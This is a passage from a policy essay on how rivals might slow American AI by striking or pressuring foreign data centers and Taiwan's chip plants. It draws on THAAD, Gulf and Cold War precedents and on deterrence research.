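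The Netherlands and Japan are further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon, specialized chemicals and equipment that chip plants use. Without ASML, plants would at first keep producing chips with the machines they have, but expansion would be very hard and repairs increasingly difficult. Losing Japanese chemicals could stop production sooner, once plants used up their stocks.

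Replacing a chip plant takes longer than replacing a data center. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A new plant also needs experienced engineers, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that much of TSMC's advantage lies in knowledge held by a small number of people. The essay predicts that a war over Taiwan would cut off everyone's access to Taiwanese chips but disrupt China's own production less.

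China would not necessarily gain from destroying the plants. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China could not quickly fill the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI compute, and that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor shock as the American one. The United States would start with about seven times as much installed compute as China, and would keep that lead for a while if new chips stopped arriving in both countries.

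The "silicon shield" is the idea that China would not risk a war over Taiwan that destroyed chips its own economy needs. As American export controls cut China off from the best of those chips, it has less to lose, and Lawfare suggests that the shield could be weakening. If China's leaders wanted to slow American AI by attacking something outside the United States, striking Taiwan's chip plants would do far more damage than striking any data center in Japan.

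### What would make the loss of foreign data centers matter?

The conclusion would change if a leading developer moved its main training run abroad. Suppose the developer lost a foreign site that held 40% of its compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the developer would need 89 days to recover. It could restart the run sooner by using chips that had been serving customers, provided it had kept a recent copy of the model elsewhere. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had failed to keep such copies of their data. A run that needed a very large number of chips in one place would be harder to move. Even then, the main beneficiaries might be other American developers, whose work would continue as before.

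If a war closed TSMC's plants, a chip shortage would prevent a burned data center in Abu Dhabi or Tokyo from being replaced for years, and chips everywhere would become more valuable. But losing 10% of the world's compute, even with no way to replace it, would slow research by less than 10% if extra compute has diminishing returns, as the 2026 simulation assumes.

Repeated strikes would keep the delay from shrinking. If an attacker destroyed a share f of the existing stock and of all new chips, the world would stay −ln(1 − f) / g years behind. For the 18% of compute outside the United States and China, the delay would be 79 days. This is close to the most that attacks on foreign data centers could achieve while American construction continued on schedule, and it would require a permanent bombing campaign in dozens of countries. Developers would presumably respond by building more at home,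 which would shorten the delay again.

Finally, the United States and China don't seem close enough for a delay of a few weeks to decide a race that only one could win. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models could do six or seven months earlier. Hacking is only one ability, and Chinese firms may have better models that they haven't released. But a six-month gap is nearly three times the 66-day delay that losing all compute outside the United States and China would cause.

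The gap could shrink, or AI systems could start to improve each other so fast that a month's delay would matter as much as a year's delay does now. A rival would then have to strike at the right moment. Developers would make up the loss from an early attack before the decisive period began, and the model would already exist if the attack came too late. The rival would also need to know that the foreign site was doing frontier research then.

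## Could a rival make hosts refuse American computing without a strike?

A rival could probably get some hosts to limit how the United States uses their territory, but making them give up American data centers would be much harder. No host is known to have refused, restricted or expelled American AI computing because another state threatened it. The clearest case of outside pressure changing what hosts build is Washington's offer of chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which got them to drop Chinese technology.

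A refusal would also hurt American AI less than a strike would, because the chips would go to another country instead of being destroyed. To slow American frontier AI this way, a rival would have to persuade many hosts at once. The rival might care more about weakening the host's partnership with the United States.

### How wedge strategies work

Political scientists call a rival's attempt to pull an ally away from its patron a wedge strategy. The rival can offer the ally rewards or threaten it. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that rewards are more likely to have large effects. In 1939, for example, Hitler kept the Soviet Union from siding with Britain and France by offering Stalin territory in Eastern Europe. Rewards work best when the rival asks for something modest, such as neutrality, because the ally gives up less than it would by changing sides.

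Crawford (2022) develops the argument in *The Power to Divide* using the alliance diplomacy of both world wars. In a talk summarized by CNA (2022), an American research organization, Crawford advised states trying to split an alliance to ask whether they can offer more than the patron can of whatever the target wants most. Iran would do badly on that test in the UAE because it can offer little besides an end to its own attacks.

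When a rival threatens a country to split it from its patron, the country becomes more afraid of the rival and has a stronger reason to stay close to its patron. In 1905 Germany tried to break up the new entente between Britain and France by challenging French claims in Morocco. This worked at first. Britain was reluctant to risk a war over Morocco, and the French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered to negotiate. Germany then insisted on an international conference, which alarmed Britain. The conference ended in France's favor, and the entente came out stronger.

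In *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), Izumikawa disputes the claim that rewards work better than threats for dividing an alliance. He argues that states trying to divide one usually prefer rewards, but turn to threats when the target's alignment looks very dangerous and they have too little to offer. Threats can also split an alliance by making the target ask for more help than its patron wants to give. When the United States kept up its embargo on China in 1953, China turned to the Soviet Union for support that Moscow could barely afford, and the friction contributed to their later split. Iran could divide the UAE from the United States in the same way, without persuading the UAE to change sides, if it kept attacking until the UAE wanted more air defense than Washington would supply.

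Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg examined nine cases in a 2022 CNA study, *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*. "Subversion" in the table means interfering in the target's domestic politics.

| Divider | Target | Years | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | France | 1904–06 | Threats | Failed and backfired |
| China | Taiwan | 1954–55 | Threats | Failed and backfired |
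| United States | Egypt | 1970s | Threats, then rewards | Succeeded |
| China | South Korea | 2013–17 | Rewards, then threats | Mixed |
| Russia | Germany | 2014–18 | Rewards, then subversion | Failed |
| Russia | Turkey | 2016–19 | Rewards | Succeeded |
| China | Australia | 2016–21 | Subversion, then threats | Failed and backfired |
| China | Philippines | 2016–21 | Threats and rewards together | Mixed |
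| Russia | Greece | 2018–19 | Subversion | Failed |

Both clear successes involved rewards, and all four attempts without rewards failed. This record probably makes threats look less effective than they are. If Izumikawa is right, dividers tend to use threats in the hardest cases, where rewards have failed or were never available. The table also leaves out any government that quietly turned down an American offer after watching a neighbor suffer.

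### What China won over THAAD

The closest precedent for pressure over an American installation is China's campaign against THAAD, an American missile-defense system deployed in South Korea to intercept North Korean missiles. China objected that the system's radar could cover Chinese territory and might weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

An American general proposed deploying THAAD in South Korea in June 2014. For the next year and a half, South Korean officials insisted that Washington had made no request and that they had made no decision. China was courting President Park Geun-hye, and in 2015 she stood beside Xi Jinping at a military parade in Beijing. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016, and Xi reportedly declined to speak to her for weeks. Park agreed to the deployment that July.

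China never announced sanctions, but according to Wallsh and colleagues, it suspended high-level defense talks, banned South Korean pop music and television dramas, discouraged tourism and held up goods at customs, while state-controlled newspapers encouraged boycotts. They also list China's denial of subsidies for electric cars with South Korean batteries. But China had refused such subsidies even before the THAAD decision, so the denial may have had a different cause.

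China was harshest on Lotte, the conglomerate that gave up a golf course for the THAAD site. Chinese authorities began tax investigations and safety inspections, and 87 of Lotte's 112 large stores in China closed, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?*, which cites an estimate of $2.2 billion in losses. Korea Economic Institute's *Why China Lost Its Battle with South Korea Over THAAD* puts the cost of the closures at $1.78 billion. Lotte eventually sold all its stores in China.

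Tourism lost more, about $7.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2017, when 3.7 million fewer Chinese tourists visited South Korea than a year earlier, according to Stangarone's *South Korean Losses from China’s THAAD Retaliation Continue to Grow*. Including losses to Lotte, confectionery exports and Chinese investment, the total passed $10 billion. CSDS (2023), a Brussels research center, reports that sales by the carmakers Hyundai and Kia fell 47% in the first half of 2017.

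Yet South Korea's exports to China grew by about 14% that year. China had not targeted the semiconductors and chemicals its own factories needed, and the Korea Economic Institute thinks the campaign failed largely because China wouldn't accept real economic losses.

The first launchers became operational in the spring of 2017. A new president, Moon Jae-in, then halted the arrival of four more for an environmental review that could have lasted over a year. Moon ordered their deployment hours after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in late July.

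On 30 October, Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD deployments, would not join American missile-defense networks, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. China said it valued the pledges, according to Xinhua's *China values ROK pledges on THAAD deployment* (2017), and the next day the two governments agreed to restore normal exchanges. China still opposed THAAD, as Asan Institute's *The US-ROK 49th Security Committee Meeting* notes.

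Wallsh and colleagues consider these assurances a partial success for China, because they limited future cooperation with the United States. APLN's *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest* replies that the assurances only restated existing policy. South Korea was already developing its own missile defense, and a military alliance with Japan would have required a change to Japan's constitution. A public promise makes an existing policy harder to change, but this one didn't prevent much cooperation. In 2023, South Korea, Japan and the United States agreed to hold annual joint exercises and share missile warnings.

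The campaign also hurt China's reputation in South Korea. The share of South Koreans who saw China as a reliable partner fell from 33% in 2016 to 14% in 2019, according to a survey that Wallsh and colleagues cite. The settlement gave Lotte little relief, because China let some group tours resume but barred them from Lotte's duty-free shops. A landowner or power company considering a contract with an American data center might learn more from Lotte's losses than from anything its government said.

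### What Iran demanded of the Gulf states

Iran's main demands in 2026 concerned American bases, airspace and intelligence rather than data centers. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said in a statement to Iran's neighbors, "I recommend that they close those bases as soon as possible" (Counter Extremism Project, *Mojtaba Khamenei, March 12, 2026*, 2026). The New Arab's *UAE doubles down on support for Washington* (2026) reports that within days Iran was offering to stop attacking Gulf states that closed the bases.

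By August, Iran also wanted the Gulf states to stop sharing intelligence with Washington and to talk Trump out of new strikes. An Iranian official said that if Trump went ahead, Iran would hit refineries, electricity grids and water infrastructure across the Gulf (Hafezi and Nakhoul, *Iran threatens to hit Gulf states if US launches new strikes*, 2026). Two weeks later, Iran warned that helping the American military would amount to joining its operations (AFP, *Iran's armed forces warn Gulf countries against assisting US military*, 2026).

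The UAE moved closer to Washington. In January, before the war, it had promised not to let anyone use its territory or airspace to attack Iran, according to The News' *UAE bars use of its airspace for military action against Iran* (2026), but Iran attacked it anyway. In April Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, told reporters that Iran's strategy would strengthen the American role in the Gulf (The National, 2026). RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* finds that the war also brought the UAE closer to Israel.

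Saudi Arabia changed its position over time. At first it too barred the United States from using its territory to strike Iran. After Iran attacked its energy facilities and its capital, it opened King Fahd Air Base to American forces, according to Kurdistan24's *Saudi Arabia Allows U.S. Use of King Fahd Air Base Amid Tensions*. In May it refused to let the United States use Saudi bases or airspace to launch Project Freedom, an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz. AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026) reports that American access continued for other purposes. Kuwait also suspended access, and Trump halted the operation, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access*.

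This is the clearest case of Gulf hosts limiting American forces, though Iranian pressure may not have caused it. The Saudis were reportedly frustrated with Trump's announcement of the plan, and they supported Pakistan's efforts to broker a deal.

Iran may have gained more in the summer. After it warned the Gulf governments, the Saudi crown prince urged Trump to delay a planned attack, and on 2 August Trump agreed to cancel it if the two sides could quickly make a deal. But Trump had repeatedly threatened Iran and then backed off, according to The Washington Post (2026), so he might have backed off again without the Saudi request. The Saudis also warned Iran that they would respond with force to any attack on their territory.

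The Washington Post reports that some Gulf governments have begun to debate whether hosting large American bases is worth it. "Trump started this war," one Gulf official said, "and we are paying the price." Still, no host is known to have closed a base.

Iran undermined its own threats by attacking states that had tried to stay out of the war. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) reports that Iran hit bases in five Gulf countries within 48 hours of the first American strikes, although their governments said the United States wasn't using their territory for the operation. JNS reports that in August Iran's top commander dismissed such statements, warning that "nothing escapes our notice".

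A host will give in to a threat only if it expects to be safer afterward. Suppose a host values an American data center at 10 and the harm from an attack at 100. If removing the data center cuts the chance of an attack from 30% to 10%, the expected harm falls by 20, which is more than the data center is worth, so the host should remove it. If the chance falls only to 25%, the expected harm falls by 5, and the host should keep it. Iran was also bombing refineries and ports, so the UAE had little reason to think evicting Amazon would protect it.

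Iran addressed its threats over computing to companies. On 31 March, the Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology firms as possible targets, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). One was G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus. Much like Lotte, G42 was a local partner under threat for its role in an American project.

### What China did to Japan

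In November 2025, China demanded that Prime Minister Takaichi retract her statement about a war over Taiwan. It advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood, and Chinese venues cancelled concerts by Japanese musicians. About 45% fewer Chinese visitors came to Japan that December than a year earlier. These measures closely resembled those China had used against South Korea.

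In January 2026 China extended the pressure to technology. It banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users or for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use. In February it put 20 Japanese companies and institutions on an export-control list and another 20 on a watch list. None of these measures required Japan to give up American data centers, and China's central demand was about Taiwan.

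Takaichi did not retract the statement, and in February her party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. Many things decide an election, but the pressure clearly didn't force her out of office. If China objected to an American AI campus in Japan, it could single out the landowner or the electricity supplier, as it did with Lotte. That would work best on a company that does a lot of business in China.

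### Has any host turned American computing away?

Alhurra, an American-funded Arabic news outlet, reported no sign of a large-scale retreat from technology investment in the Gulf in July. Soliman (2026), an analyst at the Middle East Institute, thinks Iran meant its strikes on Amazon to make the UAE hesitate about its AI plans, and that this failed because the reasons for those plans hadn't changed. The UAE's decision to redesign the Abu Dhabi campus instead of cancelling it supports this view. A government could still have turned down a project privately without outsiders knowing.

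But hosts have given up Chinese computing under American pressure. To get approval for American chips, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out Huawei hardware and sell their stakes in Chinese technology platforms, according to Responsible Statecraft. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after they drew attention in Washington.

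The chip deals are also a wedge strategy, with the United States dividing Gulf hosts from China, and they fit Crawford's account well. Washington could offer what the hosts wanted most, and China had nothing comparable. Washington's request was also limited, because the UAE had to cut its AI ties with China but could keep selling it oil. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful, China could make its own offers, which might weaken America's hold on Gulf computing more than any Iranian threat has.

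### What hosts and the United States can do

A host under pressure has several choices besides giving in completely.

| Option | Cost to the host | Effect on the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse American computing | Loses chips and investment | Helps only if the rival then leaves the host alone |
| Keep it, but bar military use | May annoy Washington | Helps only if the rival believes it |
| Add Chinese suppliers | Could lose American chips | Gives China a reason to restrain other attackers |
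| Ask for more American protection | Money and some independence | Makes attacks costlier, but ties the host more closely to one side |

A ban on military use is probably the most likely concession. In both South Korea and the Gulf, pressure came closer to limiting what the Americans could do than to removing them. Such a ban would be hard to verify, though, because even a cloud company may not know what all its customers are doing. Iran dismissed what the Gulf states said about their bases, so it probably wouldn't trust their word about servers either.

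Brookings also points out that a host government may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate data centers on its soil. It warns that as American AI came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts would gain leverage in disputes with Washington, because moving the computers would be expensive. A rival that couldn't get a host to expel a data center might still get the host to use that leverage, for example by asking the United States to call off a military operation.

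Wallsh and colleagues recommend that the United States help allies withstand economic pressure and deepen its ties with them early, so that leaving the alliance later would be harder. South Korea bore its THAAD losses largely alone, which gave other countries less reason to side with Washington. The United States has done better at deepening ties, through the chip deals. Once a host has removed its Huawei equipment and spent billions on Nvidia chips, switching back is slow and expensive.

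But an exclusive deal can also make a host more of a target. Responsible Statecraft argues that Iran put G42 on its list of targets because the company chose the American side. Iran might have threatened G42 anyway, since the UAE hosts American forces. Still, a country that used both American and Chinese equipment would be a less obvious symbol of American power, and bombing it would risk angering China. Washington ruled out that arrangement, whichigave the host one less way to protect itself and made Washington more responsible for the host's safety.

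### When investors give way before the government does

A threat can keep a data center from opening even if the host government never gives in. Lenders usually want a project to have insurance, and insurers can respond to the threat by charging more or refusing to cover war damage. The developer may then decide to build somewhere that isn't under threat, such as Ohio.

Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times. If investors saw a 2% chance each year of losing all of it, the expected loss would be about $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. The Carnegie researchers' estimate for a 100 MW site implies that a year's delay to a gigawatt would cost roughly $5.5 billion. Five years of the 2% risk would therefore cost as much as a delay of six or seven months, far longer than the UAE's two-month lead over the United States in construction.

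Some companies became more cautious. The New Arab reports that JP Morgan and several other Western banks told their staff in the region to work from home. Fear of another attack may also help explain why OpenAI's lease remains unsigned. Amazon, however, is staying.

This route doesn't require any government to back down in public, so national pride is less of an obstacle for the rival. But investors' fear fades if nothing happens, so the rival may have to attack occasionally to sustain it. The Gulf states are also unusually well placed to resist because their sovereign wealth funds can finance buildings that private lenders avoid, though those funds can't make an American developer move in. Japan and Germany would have to rely more on private investors, but investors there have much less reason to expect an attack.

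## What do the Berlin and Taiwan Strait crises show about exposed outposts?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China repeatedly pressured places that the United States wanted to hold but could not easily defend. The Soviet Union did this in Berlin in 1948–49 and 1958–61, and China did it in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and 1958. Neither openly attacked American forces, and the only places that changed hands were a few small islands that the United States had never promised to defend.

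This record is only partly reassuring for data centers. West Berlin had about two million inhabitants and an American garrison, while a data center has a small staff and its operator can often move the work elsewhere.

| Crisis | Pressure | American response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin, 1948–49 | Blockade of roads, railways and canals | Airlift | Soviet Union lifted the blockade |
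| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Shelling of Quemoy, capture of Yijiangshan | Treaty with Taiwan, nuclear threats | China gained the Dachen islands but not Quemoy or Matsu |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Bombardment to cut off Quemoy's supplies | Naval escorts, new weapons | Taiwan kept the islands |
| Berlin, 1958–61 | Deadlines for Western troops to leave | Refusal, reinforcements, talks | Troops stayed, and East Germany built the Berlin Wall |

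### Two attempts to squeeze West Berlin

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In June 1948, the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, a step toward creating a West German state. The Soviet Union responded by closing the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors, which had about five weeks' supply of food.

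The blockade put the burden of using force on the Americans. Soviet troops didn't have to shoot anyone as long as the Western powers stayed off the roads. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy through, but President Truman refused to risk a battle.

The airlift shifted that burden to the Soviet Union. A written agreement from 1945 gave the Western powers three air corridors to the city, while their road access depended on much vaguer understandings. To stop the airlift, Soviet pilots would have had to shoot down unarmed cargo planes, and they never did. The planes carried about 2.3 million tons of supplies, and the Western powers answered the blockade by cutting off trade with the Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. By then, the Western allies had founded NATO and were about to create the West German state he had hoped to prevent.

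In November 1958, Nikita Khrushchev tried a different kind of pressure, giving the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin and make it a demilitarized "free city". Otherwise, he would hand East Germany control of the access routes to the city. Western drivers would then have had to either force their way past East German officials or deal with them, which would have gone some way toward recognizing a government that the United States didn't recognize.

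Khrushchev let the deadline pass, then set another one when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy promised in a televised speech to defend West Berlin and asked Congress for over $3 billion in extra military spending. On 13 August, East Germany closed the border inside the city to stop its citizens from fleeing, and soon began building the Wall. Kennedy sent 1,500 more soldiers to West Berlin but left the Wall alone; his promise had not covered East Berlin. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October.

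### The islands that the treaty left out

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, but it kept several small islands just off the mainland coast. The most important was Quemoy, also called Kinmen, which was within artillery range of the Chinese port of Xiamen. China began shelling Quemoy heavily on 3 September 1954. The shelling killed two American officers who were advising the garrison, but the United States did not retaliate.

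In December, the United States signed a defense treaty with Chiang's government. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and other territory only if both governments agreed to add it. This wording protected Taiwan without letting Chiang drag the United States into a war over every island he held. But it showed China which islands the United States had not promised to defend. Within seven weeks, Chinese troops had captured the island of Yijiangshan, and the US Navy then helped the Nationalists evacuate the neighboring Dachen islands.

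Congress responded with a resolution that let President Eisenhower use force to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions". Eisenhower refused to say whether this included the island groups of Quemoy and Matsu. In March 1955, he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets in a war. China offered to negotiate in April, and the shelling soon died down. Historians disagree about whether the nuclear threats helped, and some give more credit to Eisenhower's willingness to talk.

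The crisis of August 1958 began with another bombardment of Quemoy, and this time China tried to cut off the garrison's supplies. *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis*, a detailed history that the analyst Morton Halperin (1966) wrote for the Pentagon, draws on classified files and interviews with most of the leading decision makers. In 2021, Halperin told the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, that the American commitment to Taiwan was still ambiguous.

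In 1954, most of the American military chiefs considered the offshore islands important but not essential to Taiwan's defense. By 1958, Chiang had stationed about 100,000 soldiers there, around a third of his army, so losing the islands might have crippled Taiwan. American officials had to consider whether to treat an attack on the islands as an attack on Taiwan itself, a question indexed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic documents.

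From 7 September, American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy. China could not stop the supplies at sea without risking a fight with American forces, the same risk the Soviet Union had faced during the Berlin airlift. According to the memoirs of Ye Fei, who commanded the Chinese guns, Mao Zedong ordered him to fire on the Nationalist ships but not on the American ones. By the end of the month, enough supplies were reaching Quemoy. In October, China paused the shelling and then announced that it would fire only on odd-numbered days, a routine that lasted until 1979.

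The islands came close to causing a much bigger war. American commanders expected to need nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields to stop an invasion of Quemoy, and accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. Eisenhower insisted on using conventional weapons first. China never invaded, so he did not have to decide whether Quemoy was worth a nuclear war.

### Pressure, probes and quick grabs

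Alexander George and Richard Smoke explain in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) why challengers often choose something milder than an attack. A challenger that believes the defender is uncommitted may try to seize the target quickly. If it is unsure about the commitment, it may probe with a small, easily reversed action. If it believes in the commitment but sees a weakness in the defender's position, it may apply controlled pressure, which it can increase or relax as it watches the response.

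The attack on Yijiangshan looks like a grab, the shelling of Quemoy in 1954 looks like a probe, and the blockade of Berlin was controlled pressure. All three let the challenger limit its risk. The Berlin blockade also gave the defender time to find a response that did not involve shooting, and the airlift was a good one.

For a data center, the closest equivalent to a blockade would be cutting its cables, disrupting its power supply or stopping deliveries of spare parts. The operator could respond by sending traffic along other cables or moving the work elsewhere, much as the Berlin airlift went over the roadblocks. The attacker would then have to give up or do something more violent.

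A missile strike would give the defender no such opportunity, because the attacker would have fired first and destroyed the chips within minutes. The closest precedent is Yijiangshan, where China quickly seized an island that the American promise did not clearly cover. The United States did not retaliate militarily, so the peaceful endings in Berlin are weak evidence about whether a rival would hesitate to bomb a data center in a country with no American defense treaty, such as the UAE.

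The vaguer promise of 1955 may have protected Quemoy better than the precise treaty had protected Yijiangshan, because China could not be sure that the United States would stay out. The vagueness was also dangerous, because Chiang could try to stretch the promise by moving more troops to the islands, and Washington had to consider nuclear war over places it had originally chosen not to guarantee. A host government could similarly put important ministries or military software on an American company's servers, hoping to make Washington care more about those servers.

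### Was the Berlin garrison a tripwire?

Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that the Western garrison protected West Berlin even though the Soviet army could easily have defeated it. The garrison had roughly 12,000 Allied troops, about 7,000 of them American. Schelling asked what so few could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." No president could have treated their deaths as a minor incident, so an attack would have led to a much larger war. The Soviet leaders knew this and did not attack the city.

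Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute this in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They point out that Soviet and East German archives contain no discussion of invading West Berlin during the crises, even as a contingency. Soviet and East German leaders talked about the East German economy, the flow of refugees and how to get the West to recognize East Germany. In the summer of 1961, they worried about whether they could deter NATO from responding to the border closure. Reiter and Poast therefore argue that the garrison can't have deterred an invasion, because nobody was planning one.

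That conclusion goes too far. If the garrison made an invasion obviously too dangerous, Soviet officials would have had no reason to plan one, and the archives would look the same. The documents show that the soldiers didn't stop an imminent attack, but they can't show what Stalin or Khrushchev would have wanted if the Western troops had gone home.

Reiter and Poast's other evidence is harder to dismiss. Attacks that killed American troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 did not lead the public to demand a bigger war, and the United States eventually withdrew from both. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. These cases, and that of the two officers killed on Quemoy, are reasons not to read too much into the pattern of 2019 and early 2020, when the United States used force against Iran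 or its allies only after an American death.

Even a credible tripwire may fail if the attacker expects to win before help arrives. Reiter and Poast give the example of Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and refused after Kim told him there might be 20,000. By that autumn, the United States had withdrawn all but a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and in April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion, provided it was quick. He still thought the United States might intervene, but expected it to be too late.

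By then, the Communists had also won the civil war in China, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Reiter and Poast accept that the American withdrawal alone doesn't explain the invasion. But Stalin's questions suggest that he cared about what the troops could do on the battlefield, not only about how Washington would react if they died.

Other scholars think more highly of small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small deployment makes it hard for the defender to back down, because of nationalism at home. In *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani studied American allies since the Second World War and found that deterrence worked better when a larger share of American military capability was on the ally's territory, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the country. Their result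 supports having forces in the country, but it doesn't show whether those forces deterred attackers because they could fight or because they were likely to die.

Reiter and Poast's argument implies that a data center would benefit more from air defenses that can shoot down drones than from a few soldiers posted at the gate. An attacker with missiles doesn't need to conquer the site before reinforcements arrive, so guards would not slow it down. The strike might not even kill guards housed away from the server halls.

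### What surveys say about tripwires

Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested whether having American troops in a country would make the public more willing to defend it. In an experiment described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), they showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of imaginary crises in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details of each crisis, including the number of American troops in the attacked country.

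| Change in the scenario | Effect on support for intervening, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| A few thousand American troops in the country, instead of none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of troops, instead of none | +3 |
| A defense treaty with the victim | +5 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected, instead of several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 casualties expected, instead of several hundred | −17 |
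| Success unlikely, instead of almost certain | −15 |

If the effects can be added together, a treaty and a large American force would raise support by about eight points, which is less than half of the drop caused by expecting more than 10,000 casualties. The participants seemed to care much more about casualties and the chance of winning than about whether Americans were already there.

The aggressor in these scenarios had not attacked the American troops who served as the tripwire. Musgrave and Ward tested the effect of such attacks in two experiments, reported in a later working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. They published further work on the question as *The Tripwire Effect* in 2023.

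Other surveys have found that deaths do matter to the public in some situations. Reiter and Poast describe a study by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly if the invader had killed 20 Americans.

These experiments probably understate how easily a president could retaliate for an attack on a data center. Joining a land war could kill thousands of Americans, but firing a few cruise missiles at a drone base might kill none, at least at first, so the participants' dislike of casualties and failure would count less against a limited strike. A president can also order a limited strike before the public has formed an opinion, as Trump did two days after the Kirkuk rocket attack.

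A data center would still make a poor tripwire, because a strike on one might kill few Americans or none. Revenge seems to be the strongest motive in the surveys, and the public probably wouldn't demand much of it for destroyed chips.

### Does backing down invite another test?

Reputation is the other reason a patron might fight for something of little value in itself. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that abandoning Quemoy would demoralize Taiwan and make other Asian allies doubt American promises. The American public may not have agreed, since the State Department's mail that September ran about four to one against the administration's policy.

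Neither giving way nor standing firm settled these disputes for good. China tested the offshore islands again three years after the Americans helped to evacuate the Dachens. The retreat may not explain this, because the Soviet Union also renewed its pressure on Berlin nine years after its blockade had failed completely.

Scholars disagree about how much a reputation for firmness matters. Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's current power and interests. Khrushchev's repeated retreats from his Berlin deadlines, for example, did not lead Western officials to dismiss his next threat. But Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Huth's study of deterrence crises had similar findings.

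If Press is right, Washington could ignore an attack on a minor data center in Japan without weakening its promise to defend the country, because its interest in Japan would be as strong as before. A rival would learn only that the United States cared little about that building. But it might reasonably infer the same about other data centers, even if not about Japan's territory as a whole.

### Moving the work, and making promises about it

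Truman could not move West Berlin, and abandoning it would have left two million people under Soviet control, so the United States had a strong reason to stay. The people who rely on a data center, by contrast, need not suffer much if it is destroyed, because an operator with spare capacity can move its customers' work from Abu Dhabi to Ohio.

This flexibility protects the computing but may weaken deterrence. In the model of the attacker's choice, spare capacity halved the value of the damage at an allied site to 10 and turned the attacker's gain of 5 into a loss of 5. But if Washington cared less because little was lost, the risk of retaliation might fall from 30% to 10%. The attacker's payoff would then be 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, the same as without the spare capacity. The United States would still be better off because the strike would do half as much damage, but the attacker would be just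 as willing to strike.

A public promise could restore some of the lost risk. If a president declared that the United States would respond to any attack on the Abu Dhabi campus, doing nothing afterward would be embarrassing even if no Americans had died and every customer had kept working. In *Biden's in Europe to reassure nervous allies. When does reassurance work?* (Good Authority, 2021), the political scientist Brian Blankenship explains that troop numbers can change quickly, while public statements put a country's reputation at stake. He also cites studies suggesting that presidential statements and visits make an ally less likely to become a target. But American presidents have made an average of eight such statements a year since 1950, so another general expression of support might not impress a rival much.

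A president would find it harder to justify breaking a specific promise to defend a site than a vague one. In *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, Reiter and Greenhill (2024) argue from two survey experiments that vague treaty language lets leaders shape whether the public sees a duty to intervene. A president who wanted to avoid a fight could say that a fire in a server hall was not the kind of attack the treaty meant. That would be much less convincing if the president had already promised to defend that site by name.

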